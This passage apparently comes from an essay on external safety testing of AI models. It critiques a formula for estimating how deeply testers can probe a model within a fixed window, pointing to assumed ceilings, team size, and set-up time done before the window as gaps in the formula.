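The formula can't prove that a ceiling exists, because it assumes one. It also treats the ceiling as fixed, whereas testers can learn during a testing window or persuade a company to give them more access. It combines access and expertise into one number, so it can't show which a team lacks. Real progress is less smooth than the curve. A team may learn nothing for a week while it repairs its harness and then find a serious problem in an afternoon.

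A single value of d also hides differences between dangers. The same team might have a ceiling of 0.9 for knowledge of virology and close to zero for a backdoor. The formula also leaves out the size of the team. Twelve people working for 5 days and three people working for 20 days both provide 60 days of work, but the larger team can't speed up an experiment in which each step depends on the last result.

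Finally, the formula counts all set-up as happening inside the window, but testers can do some of it beforehand if the company gives them documentation, a working harness and an earlier checkpoint to practise on. In the example, cutting the set-up time for deep access from 10 days to 5 would raise the depth of a five-day test from 0.35 to 0.57.
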